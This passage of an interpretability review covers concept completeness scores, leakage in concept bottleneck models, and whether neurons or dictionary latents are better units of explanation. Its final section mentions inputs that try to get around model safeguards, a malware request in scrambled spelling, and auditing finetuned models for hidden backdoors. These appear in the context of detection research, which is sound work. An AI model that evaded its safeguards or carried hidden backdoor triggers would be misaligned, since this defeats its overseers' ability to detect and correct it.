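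Birardi and Paulo tested their names by suppressing the groups of latents for one city, state and capital and activating the groups for another. Starting from each of the 49 other states, they tried to make the model answer "Austin". This worked for 40 states with the automatic groups, for 38 when the groups for Texas came from a person's labels, and for none with random latents. The named groups therefore contain latents that control the answer. But 21 labeled latents worked almost as well as the much larger automatic groups, so a set of latents can change an answer without explaining most of the influence behind it.

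Across all pairs of states, the method changed the answer as intended in 73% of cases. It succeeded slightly more often for book authors (78%), but much less often for company founders (42%) and painters' first names (19%). The scores for the Dallas prompt may therefore be higher than those for a typical prompt, particularly since researchers have studied this example so often.

A stricter score would count a latent only if its label passed a test. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) tests labels for groups of neurons, rather than latents, by having a language model predict from each label which words drive the group and which outputs it promotes. Nobody seems to have combined such a test with the replacement score. Doing so could lower the score considerably even if most labels passed, because every latent on a path would need a label that passed. With 80% of each node's input coming from latents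 or tokens and paths averaging 2.3 links, the replacement score is about 0.60. It would fall to about 0.36 if labels failed for a fifth of that input at every step.

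## Can a score show that a list of concepts is complete?

Researchers who study image and text classifiers have a completeness score for lists of concepts, which depends on how many correct answers a model can still give when it has only those concepts to work with. This differs from the completeness of an attribution graph, which depends on error nodes. A low score usually means that the list lacks information the classifier needs. A high score is weaker evidence that the list is complete, because a long list of random directions can also score well.

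### Accuracy from concepts alone

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, treat each concept as a direction in the activations at one layer of a trained classifier. For each part of an input, such as a patch of an image or ten consecutive words, they measure how far the activation extends along each direction and set low values to zero. They keep only these concept scores, $v(x)$, and train a map $g$ that turns them back into activations. The rest of the classifier, $h$, then runs on the result. If $f$ is the whole classifier, $y$ the correct label and $a_r$ the accuracy of random guessing, completeness is

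$$\eta = \frac{\max_g \Pr[\,h(g(v(x))) = y\,] - a_r}{\Pr[\,f(x) = y\,] - a_r}$$

For example, a classifier might be right 90% of the time on a task where guessing is right 10% of the time. If it is right 74% of the time using only the concept scores, the list's completeness is (74 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 0.8.

A score of 0.8 doesn't mean that the list contains four fifths of the concepts. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs whether an odd number of independent yes-or-no concepts are present. Someone who knows all but one of the concepts can only guess the answer, so completeness stays at 0 until the last concept is added, then jumps to 1.

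### Shapes, animals and film reviews

Yeh and colleagues also used the score to find concepts. They trained the directions and the map together to recover the correct labels, and rewarded directions that were close to their most similar examples and different from one another.

The first test used artificial images containing up to 15 kinds of shape, only five of which affected the labels. Graduate students looked at the image patches closest to each discovered concept and picked the shape the patches had in common. They identified all five relevant shapes with the new method, but an average of 3.9 with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most.

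For a classifier of 50 kinds of animal, the method found 53 concepts, and the completeness score stayed above 0.9 over a range of training settings. One concept was grass, which mattered for classifying squirrels, rabbits and bobcats.

For a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, a set of only four concepts had a completeness of 0.97. The classifier was about 90% accurate, so predictions from the concepts alone were about 89% accurate. Two concepts covered negative remarks, one covered mostly comments on the plot, and one covered praise such as "excellent". Adding five phrases typical of the most strongly negative concept to every review lowered the classifier's average output from 0.516 to 0.103, so the classifier responds to this kind of text.

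However, most of these concepts come close to restating the answer. A single concept, "the model classifies this review as positive", would determine every answer without explaining how the model reached it. *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (2023) found something similar in the language model BERT. A list of five concepts had the most impact on predictions for news articles with four topics, and the best list length tended to increase with the number of classes.

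That work also shows that a low score can be misleading. Ten concepts recovered more accuracy than five, but with 50 or 100 the training failed completely. A longer list that includes the shorter one can't contain less information, so a low score may only mean that the map or the concepts were badly trained.

### Sharing credit among concepts

To divide a list's completeness among its $m$ concepts, Yeh and colleagues use Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. A concept's share is the average amount it adds to completeness, over every order in which one could build up the list:

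$$s_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\bigl[\eta(S \cup \{i\}) - \eta(S)\bigr]$$

Suppose concept A has a completeness score of 0.5 alone, B has 0.4, and together they have 0.8. A adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.45. B's share is 0.35, and the two shares add up to 0.8. This method also gives credit to concepts that work only in combination. If two concepts score 0 separately and 1 together, each gets 0.5.

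The four film review concepts scored 0.28, 0.31, 0.17 and 0.14. The scores add up to 0.90, but in theory they should add up to 0.97. The researchers estimated the scores by regression, which may explain the gap.

### The right answers or the model's answers?

The score compares the model's answers with the correct labels, even though the concepts are supposed to explain the model. Two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on up to 20% of inputs, if they make their mistakes on different ones. A list of concepts could therefore have a completeness of 1 without reproducing any of the model's mistakes, which are often what people most want to understand.

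Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, instead measure how closely any function of the concepts can match the model's own outputs. They prove that

$$\text{completeness error} \le \text{output error} \le L \times \text{reconstruction error}$$

The output error is how much the model's outputs change when it runs on the activations rebuilt from the concepts. $L$ is the most that the rest of the model can amplify a change in the activations. A list that reconstructs activations perfectly is therefore complete in this sense, whatever its concepts mean. Kůr and colleagues say that meaning needs a separate evaluation.

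In tests on ResNet-50, an image classifier, the output error was only about a quarter or a tenth of the limit, depending on the layer. This was partly because most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that had little effect on the rest of the network. Reconstruction error can therefore make a list of concepts look much less complete for the task than it is.

### Random concepts

A trained map can use any information in the concept scores, even if the concepts have no meaning. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and two arbitrary concepts measure $2x + y$ and $x - y$. If the concept scores are 7 and 2, adding them gives $3x = 9$, so $x = 3$ and $y = 1$. The map can recover the activation exactly, so the two meaningless concepts have a completeness of 1.

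*VLG-CBM* (2024) proves a general version of this for linear classifiers. As the number of random directions grows, the expected error of a classifier that uses them falls steadily, reaching zero when there are as many directions as the activation has dimensions. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) point out that fewer directions are enough if the activations occupy only part of the space.

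One test used concept bottleneck models, introduced in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). Such a model first predicts a list of named concepts, then uses only those predictions to choose its answer. On the image dataset CIFAR-100, longer lists of random directions brought the model's accuracy closer to that of an unrestricted classifier. Lists of meaningful concepts did only slightly better than random lists of the same length.

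The same researchers also used simple pictures in which every object has a known shape, color and texture, and these three properties determine its class. They compared a trained final classifier with a fixed rule that gives the right class whenever the concepts are right. The rule can use each concept only for what its name means.

| How the model learned its concepts | Trained classifier | Fixed rule |
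|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of picture | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, abstract patterns | 100% | 21% |
| Labels from CLIP, an image-text model | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector | 100% | 4% |

Guessing would be right about 3% of the time. In the bottom row, the concepts are almost useless if each has to match its name, so that "red" means red, but they still contain enough information for the trained classifier to solve the task perfectly.

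A high score is harder to reach with a short list of concepts than with a long one. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), the 50 concepts ranked as most important gave almost 28 percentage points higher accuracy than 50 chosen at random from the same vocabulary, but the random choices caught up as the lists grew. Although these random lists contained meaningful concepts rather than random directions, they also show that a long list can score well without careful selection. The high score of the four film review concepts is therefore more impressive than the same score would be for thousands of concepts.

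A simple improvement would be to replace the accuracy of guessing in the formula with the accuracy of a list of random directions of the same length. If random directions got 66% in the invented example, the score would fall from 0.8 to (74 − 66) / (90 − 66) = 0.33. Yeh and colleagues compared their method with other ways of finding concepts, but not with random directions.

Even a list of sensible concepts with a high score isn't necessarily the right one. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) used GPT-3 twice to generate a list of concepts for the image dataset ImageNet. Models built on the two lists had accuracies of 71.95% and 71.89%, but they could use quite different concepts and weights for the same image.

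### Leakage and side channels

Leakage means that a concept's predicted value contains information beyond the concept itself. A model might give "has wings" a probability of 0.02 for cats and 0.04 for dogs. Neither animal has wings, but a classifier can use the difference to tell them apart. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) shows that leakage can occur even when the concepts are empty.

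A model can also predict correctly from concepts with irrelevant names. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) replaces every concept name in an existing method with a random phrase, such as "bird pizza", and gives examples in which the model still predicts correctly from one or two of these phrases. The existing method assigns each concept to particular classes before labeling the images, so even a random phrase could mark its classes.

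One way to detect leakage is to train one classifier on the true concept labels and another on the model's predicted values, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) does. If the second classifier does better, the predicted values must contain information that the labels don't. Another way is to remove the most important concepts and see how quickly accuracy falls. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) found that it fell slowly for random concepts, presumably because each contains a little information about everything.

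Some models have an open side channel, a set of unlabeled activations that the final classifier can use alongside the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that this is often necessary because real concept lists are almost always incomplete. In one experiment on recognizing bird species, a model with only 22 concepts was 47.6% accurate. Adding 500 unlabeled activations raised accuracy to 73.3%, and the larger model predicted the concepts almost as well as the first.

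Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that a model with a side channel can be as interpretable as one without, at least by the usual measures. When people corrected the model's concepts, its answers improved. On average, 4.3 of its five largest weights for a species were also among the top five in the model without a side channel. This is good evidence that the model uses its concepts sensibly, but it doesn't show how much of an answer comes from them, because 500 smaller weights can add up to a large effect.

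*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) measures this more directly by replacing the side channel with something that doesn't depend on the input and calculating the share of predictions that stay the same. Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels, but penalizing this reliance during training reduced it substantially.

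Heavy reliance on the side channel doesn't prove that the list of concepts is incomplete. Suppose the right answer is "yes" only when exactly one of two concepts is present. The two concepts determine the answer, but a classifier that only adds up weighted concepts can't compute it, so it would need the side channel.

### Neurons and principal components

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compares neurons with principal components in AlexNet, an early image classifier. It uses two measures of completeness that don't require training a map.

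The first measure is the share of variance explained. In one of AlexNet's later layers, 42 principal components explained 80% of the variance, while it took 2,782 neurons to explain as much. The second measure is how much accuracy the network loses when researchers remove components or neurons one after another. In most layers, removing the components with the most variance reduced accuracy more than removing the neurons with the most variance.

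To test interpretability, Dey and colleagues showed 22 participants two rows of images for each neuron or principal component. One row was ordered along the neuron's or component's direction, and the other was shuffled. Participants had to choose the row with a coherent transition, and in every layer they did better on average with principal components than with neurons.

Principal components are by definition the directions that explain the most variance for their number, so the variance result was guaranteed. The ablation result is more informative, but removing a high-variance component also removes more activity than removing a single neuron does. The user study is the best evidence that components are easier to interpret, although recognizing a smooth transition is easier than naming what changes. In Yeh and colleagues' study, one principal component showed two different shapes in all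 ten of its closest patches, so a component can explain a lot of variance and still mix concepts.

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) randomly rotated the activations of an AlexNet layer, which preserves their information, and found that the new directions matched fewer visual concepts than the original neurons did. Two sets of directions can therefore be equally complete even though one is easier to name.

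### Adapting the score to language models

Most of these experiments use tasks with a fixed set of answers. A language model chooses from tens of thousands of possible next tokens, and several may be reasonable. A completeness score for open-ended text should therefore compare the model's full set of probabilities before and after the substitution. Loss recovered comes close to this. It has the same form as the formula of Yeh and colleagues, but it measures loss instead of accuracy, and its baseline is a zeroed activation instead of guessing.

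The length of the list would matter even more. The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so a map could recover it exactly from 2,304 random directions. A typical dictionary has far more latents than that. A useful score would have to limit how many concepts can be active at once and compare the list with a random one under the same limit.

To show that a list of concepts is complete, a score would also need concept values that come from the names and the text instead of the model's activations. The fixed rule for colored shapes shows how much difference this can make. The closest equivalent for language models is Paulo and Belrose's experiment, which used activations predicted from labels.

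A score for one task also doesn't measure how well the concepts explain the rest of the model's computation. The four film review concepts, for example, would be almost useless for predicting whether the next verb is singular or plural. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows what a broader test could look like. It uses 113 labeled tasks and checks how well simple classifiers can solve them from Pythia-160M's residual stream, a dictionary's reconstruction of it, or just one, two or five of the dictionary's latents. The two kinds of dictionary it compares perform about equally well. However, the tasks cover only things that people thought to label.

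Other recent attempts make some of these changes. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) measures the share of a language model's predictions that stay the same when the model runs on a reconstruction built from concepts. This tests agreement with the model rather than with the correct labels, but still only for classification. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a similar measure for image models. Ten concepts gave the same prediction as the full dictionary for 62 to 88% of images. This comparison is with the dictionary, so it doesn't account for anything the dictionary failed to reconstruct.

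*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* uses reconstruction error as its main measure of completeness, on the grounds that nobody has a list of all the concepts a language model should contain. Low error is a reasonable minimum requirement, since a dictionary that reconstructs activations badly can't be a complete description of them, but it doesn't show whether people can name any of the latents.

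## Does the answer change when neurons are the units?

Studies from 2026 report that people can understand a far larger share of neurons than earlier work found. In one large language model, an estimated 90% of the positive and negative sides of neurons have one main function. But most of these figures cover only a neuron's strong activations. Large models can also need thousands of neurons per layer on every token, while a typical dictionary uses tens or hundreds of latents.

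### Why researchers set neurons aside

Early attempts to label neurons went badly. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14 in Anthropic's 2023 study. Cammarata writes in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable in OpenAI's labeling project, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata started that project and now works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools.

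*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives three reasons why the field moved away from neurons. A single neuron often fires on several unrelated inputs. Networks seemed to represent the same concept differently from layer to layer, which would make it hard to relate neurons in different layers. Some computations, such as recalling a fact, seemed to involve many neurons.

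The great advantage of neurons is that they leave no reconstruction error. If neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$ and writes along the fixed direction $w_i$, the output of its MLP block is exactly

$$\sum_i a_i\,w_i$$

When neurons are the units, variance explained and loss recovered are both 100% before anyone has written a label, so neither measures understanding. The causal share needs no error nodes for MLP blocks. Neurons also don't depend on a dictionary's width or random seed, so two teams that study the same model will study the same units. But neurons belong to the MLP blocks, so labeling all of them would still not explain what determines which tokens the attention layers attend to.

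### Gated neurons and their two poles

In most current language models, each neuron multiplies two numbers. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) gives the formula for such a gated block with input $h$:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_{\text{down}}\bigl(\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,h)\odot W_{\text{up}}\,h\bigr)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry. A common choice for $\sigma$ is SiLU, which turns $x$ into $x/(1+e^{-x})$. This is close to $x$ when $x$ is large and positive, and it never falls below about −0.28. Each neuron has one row of $W_{\text{gate}}$, one row of $W_{\text{up}}$ and one column of $W_{\text{down}}$, which is its output direction $w_i$.

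The gate and up values can each be positive or negative:

| Gate value | Up value | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.28 |
| −3 | −2 | 0.28 |

A neuron's poles are the two signs of its activation. The positive pole adds a multiple of $w_i$ to the residual stream, and the negative pole subtracts one. In a gated neuron, each pole can arise from two combinations of gate and up signs. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in their paper on *GLUScope*, a tool for inspecting such neurons, report that the four combinations sometimes have quite different functions. When the gate value is negative, though, the activation can only be strong if the up value is very large.

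Counting poles gives a higher share than counting neurons would. For example, a neuron that fires positively on legal text and negatively on recipes has two unrelated jobs, but each of its poles has only one. Counting poles is still fair for comparing neurons with dictionaries, because most dictionaries also need two latents for a direction that the model uses with both signs. If 90% of poles have one main job, then between 80% and 90% of neurons have one main job at each pole, depending on how often two of the remaining poles belong to the same neuron.

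The definition of "activation" also varies. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* uses only the gate's output, $\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}h)$. With SiLU, this output is never strongly negative, so researchers using this definition would see little of the negative pole.

### Small circuits of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues tested whether producing a behavior takes more neurons than latents in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). They ran Llama 3.1 8B on verb agreement sentences from Marks and colleagues, such as "The secretaries near the cars". Using 300 pairs of sentences, they estimated each neuron's effect on the model's choice of verb and kept the neurons with the largest effects. They then set all other neurons to their average activations and tested the model on 40 new pairs.

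A circuit of roughly 100 of the model's approximately 459,000 neurons was enough to control its choice of verb, and a circuit of about 200 was almost perfectly faithful and complete. Circuits built from *Llama Scope* latents were no smaller, even though they could include error nodes.

Earlier comparisons favored latents partly because of which units they treated as neurons. Marks and colleagues compared latents with single coordinates of a block's output. Arora and colleagues used the true neurons, which are the hidden units inside the block, and their circuits were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates. They suggest that this is because the nonlinearity acts on each hidden unit separately, which makes training more likely to align features with single units. This doesn't hold for output coordinates. The low scores that human raters gave to single coordinates in the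 study by Marks and colleagues may therefore not apply to hidden units.

The rest of the gap closed when the researchers changed how they estimate effects. Their method, RelP, treats the model's nonlinear steps as linear for a given input and needs one backward pass instead of ten. They use RelP only to choose the neurons, and run the final test on the original model.

Even a small circuit may be too large for people to read. When the researchers also removed links between neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 links for faithfulness to stay above 80%. They list circuit size as a limitation, because a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

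They also traced how the instruction-tuned version of the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method found 257 neurons with large effects, and the researchers picked 23 with particularly meaningful automatic labels. These formed six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", which matched the groups Anthropic had found with a cross-layer transcoder in a different model. Changing the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. In most of the 50 questions they tried, they could switch the answer from the capital to the state by changing a single neuron, labeled as firing on "is" in statements about state capitals.

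The 23 neurons are only 9% of the 257, and some of their labels fit their group only loosely. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group has a label about words ending in "un". The case shows that neurons with names can control an answer, but not how many of the other 234 neurons people could name.

### One main job for 90% of poles

Cammarata made such an estimate in October 2026, for all neurons rather than one circuit. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% had two related jobs, and about 2 to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

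These three groups already add up to about 100%, so hardly any poles are left that could have two unrelated functions, though this depends on what counts as related. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this pattern recursive generalization.

Someone who saw only the finished neuron might reasonably call "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated. The neuron's history gives a reason to connect them, but people are also good at finding connections between arbitrary things. A useful control would mix passages from two neurons and count how often the auditors still find one main job.

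The figure also depends on how many weak activations the audit includes. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and people around him, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata says weak activations mostly add related things like these. In small samples of strong activations that received a closer look, about 97% of cases were not arbitrary mixtures.

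Some neurons seemed to have extra jobs because the audit tool used only earlier text. It missed, for example, that the Titanic neuron often fires when the next word is "boat". A better tool would therefore raise the share of neurons with one job, while a stricter definition of "one job" would lower it. Cammarata accepts that the number is sensitive to such choices and included it partly because early reviewers wanted a rough figure.

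Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had talked with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire's stake doesn't justify dismissing the estimate, but it makes replication by an outside group more valuable.

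### Neurons in image models

Part of Cammarata's case comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier that supplied the best-known examples of polysemantic neurons. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. In a version with a modified architecture but the same size and training data, 99 to 100% were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also mostly interpretable. The larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars instead of the single neuron that covered many kinds of car in smaller ones.

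Superposition should produce more unrelated mixtures in a network with fewer neurons, so this result is evidence against it as the main explanation for those in InceptionV1. It also suggests that some of what people could not name in older networks came from flaws in their design. The result may not apply to language models, because they have to represent far more than image classifiers do.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, ran three online experiments with 481 people on two other image models, the classifiers ResNet50 and VGG16. They tested whether people could recognize what the images that most strongly activated a unit had in common and find the same pattern in new images. People did consistently better with dictionary directions than with neurons, and the advantage grew in deeper layers.

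People also found ResNet50 the easier of the two networks to interpret, but only when they judged dictionary directions. Its concepts seem to line up less well with single neurons. A network can therefore score low on neurons because it spreads its concepts over several of them, even when people would recognize the concepts.

The two sets of results don't directly contradict each other. Cammarata accepts that deep layers of the original InceptionV1 are messy and blames its architecture, and ResNet50 and VGG16 are also old designs. The experiments compare two kinds of unit and don't estimate the share of neurons that people can name. But they are the best-controlled human evidence on the question. Repeating them on Cammarata's retrained networks would be a good test of whether those networks still need a dictionary.

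### What a neuron writes

Most labels describe the text that makes a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap instead looked at what each neuron adds to the residual stream. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fires on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but in both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John", a word that doesn't appear in the neuron's automatic label.

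Researchers used a tool called the J-lens to interpret neurons' output directions and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure counts cases rather than neurons, so it doesn't mean that people can name 99% of neurons. A neuron can also avoid adding two unrelated concepts without adding one that anyone can identify. The figure also doesn't measure variety in the inputs. A neuron's output always lies along the same line, so it is bound to look more uniform than the text that activates it.

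"Adds John" describes the neuron's effect, but to explain an answer or predict what the model will do, a person also needs to know when the neuron fires. Still, the finding suggests that some neurons failed earlier tests because their labels described their inputs instead of their outputs. Paulo and colleagues had a similar case, a dictionary latent for reputation that they could label only by its output.

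Shone and Dunlap also tested the other two reasons for not using neurons as the units. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They usually had to switch off many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A fact that involves many neurons can therefore still be readable, though it needs a longer explanation.

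### How many neurons does a token need?

Unlike a dictionary latent, which is off on most tokens, a gated neuron almost never has an activation of exactly zero. Researchers therefore have to leave out the weak activations to keep an explanation short enough to read. This raises the question of how much they can leave out, as reconstruction error does for dictionaries.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper to Cammarata's essay. Each layer of this mixture-of-experts model has many small MLP blocks called experts. A router sends each token to a few of them, and one shared expert processes every token. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero on each token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

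That is a small increase in loss compared with those from dictionary substitutions, especially since the test covers the whole model rather than one layer, but it isn't negligible. If the intact loss were 2.0, it would rise to 2.058, and the typical probability of the correct next token would fall by about 6%. On the hypothetical scaling curve where a loss of 2.14 corresponded to 10% effective compute, a loss of 2.058 corresponds to 35%.

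The 92.2% figure also excludes the shared expert. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) explains that the test kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and every neuron in the shared expert. Counting the shared expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked the neurons in the chosen and shared experts together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss.

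inneratom-ai then ran this test on 23 open models, 17 of them dense, meaning that every token passes through the same MLP blocks. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the larger model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs on each token rose about twentyfold.

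| Dense family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons on an average token, or about 4,600 in each of its 62 layers. If people could not understand 3% of them, as in the Qwen3-32B audits, about 8,600 neurons per token would have no explanation. Even if people could name all 286,000, that would be too many labels for anyone to read to understand a single prediction.

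This result doesn't refute the 90% estimate, because a neuron can have one clear job in a model that uses very many neurons. But it does show that a high nameable share for neurons is a different achievement from the same share for a dictionary with 100 active latents. The small circuits that Arora and colleagues found are consistent with this result, because they explain one difference, such as "is" versus "are", while next-token loss depends on everything the model needs to predict ordinary text.

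Mixture-of-experts models may also be unusually easy to interpret. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee compared experts with dense MLP blocks by testing how well classifiers could detect concepts from only a few neurons. Expert neurons were consistently less polysemantic, and the gap widened in models that send each token to a smaller fraction of their experts. But Cammarata found the two designs roughly similar.

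The router could explain part of this difference, since sending an expert neuron only certain tokens can make it look selective. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The test didn't include Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in which routing depends much less on which token the router receives, so the results may not apply to that model.

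### Predicting a neuron from its description

Tigges and colleagues also tested whether descriptions of neurons are accurate enough to predict what the neurons do. They first traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped these small circuits into modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. A few were mixed, such as a Colorado neuron with a rare "Tornado" mode. Colorado and tornadoes have little in common as topics, but both "Colorado" and "Tornado" end in "ado", so people could disagree about whether this neuron does one thing or two.

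AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote the descriptions. Given a description, a language model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. However, a description that is too broad can still score well on this test, as it can on other detection tests that use random text for comparison. Models could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens, which is good evidence that the descriptions capture what activates a neuron most strongly.

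The most demanding test was simulation. A model predicted the neuron's activation token by token from the description, and the researchers measured how much of the damage from removing the neuron these predictions repaired. They report 73%, as a share of the damage that could be repaired at all. If $D$ is the damage to the model, the score has the form

$$\frac{D_{\text{removed}} - D_{\text{simulated}}}{D_{\text{removed}} - D_{\text{ceiling}}}$$

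where $D_{\text{ceiling}}$ is the damage that would remain in the best case. Suppose removing a neuron does 10 units of damage and even the best case leaves 2. A score of 73% then means that the simulation repaired 5.8 of the 8 repairable units, or 58% of the total damage.

This looks far better than the result of Paulo and Belrose, whose simulated latents replaced an MLP block no better than zeros did, but the two tests are very different. Tigges and colleagues measured the damage from a single neuron with the rest of the model intact, while Paulo and Belrose simulated all of a transcoder's latents together, so the errors from each latent could add up.

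The 73% also applies only where the neuron is strongly active. Tigges and colleagues have a good reason to focus on this range, because neurons have most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations or below the 3rd. But testing strong activations reveals little about false positives, which were the main problem for Paulo and Belrose.

The descriptions also differed, because the agents in the newer study could experiment on each neuron before describing it. Some of the improvement may come from better descriptions rather than neurons being better units. A fair comparison would have the same agents describe both neurons and latents from one block, use each set of descriptions to simulate the whole block on ordinary text, and compare each result with a baseline of zeros. In a mixture-of-experts model, the reader would also have to predict the router's choices or take them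 from the model.

### Neurons on unfamiliar text

Descriptions that work on ordinary text may fail on the inputs that matter most for safety. testingthewaters (2026) raises this objection to the Goodfire studies in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. One purpose of interpretability is to anticipate harmful behavior in new situations, so an explanation should predict more about the model's behavior than a person could guess by reading the prompt.

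testingthewaters proposes testing neurons on patterns that the model must learn from the prompt itself, on gibberish, on tokens known to cause strange behavior, on system prompts and on attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Dictionaries have already had trouble with such text, as when error nodes filled the graph for a malware request in scrambled spelling. Neurons have no error nodes, so the same problem would be harder to notice. The neurons would still account for the whole output of every MLP block, but their usual labels might no longer describe why they fired.

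In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on less ordinary cases. They chose the neurons by what activates them and what they output, then used them without further training. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labeled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods. They also helped an auditor find behaviors that developers had hidden in finetuned models, including backdoors, which make a model behave differently when it sees a trigger. Labels for neurons can therefore be useful outside ordinary text, although the fact that trained classifiers did better suggests that the chosen neurons miss some of what the models represent about harmful text.
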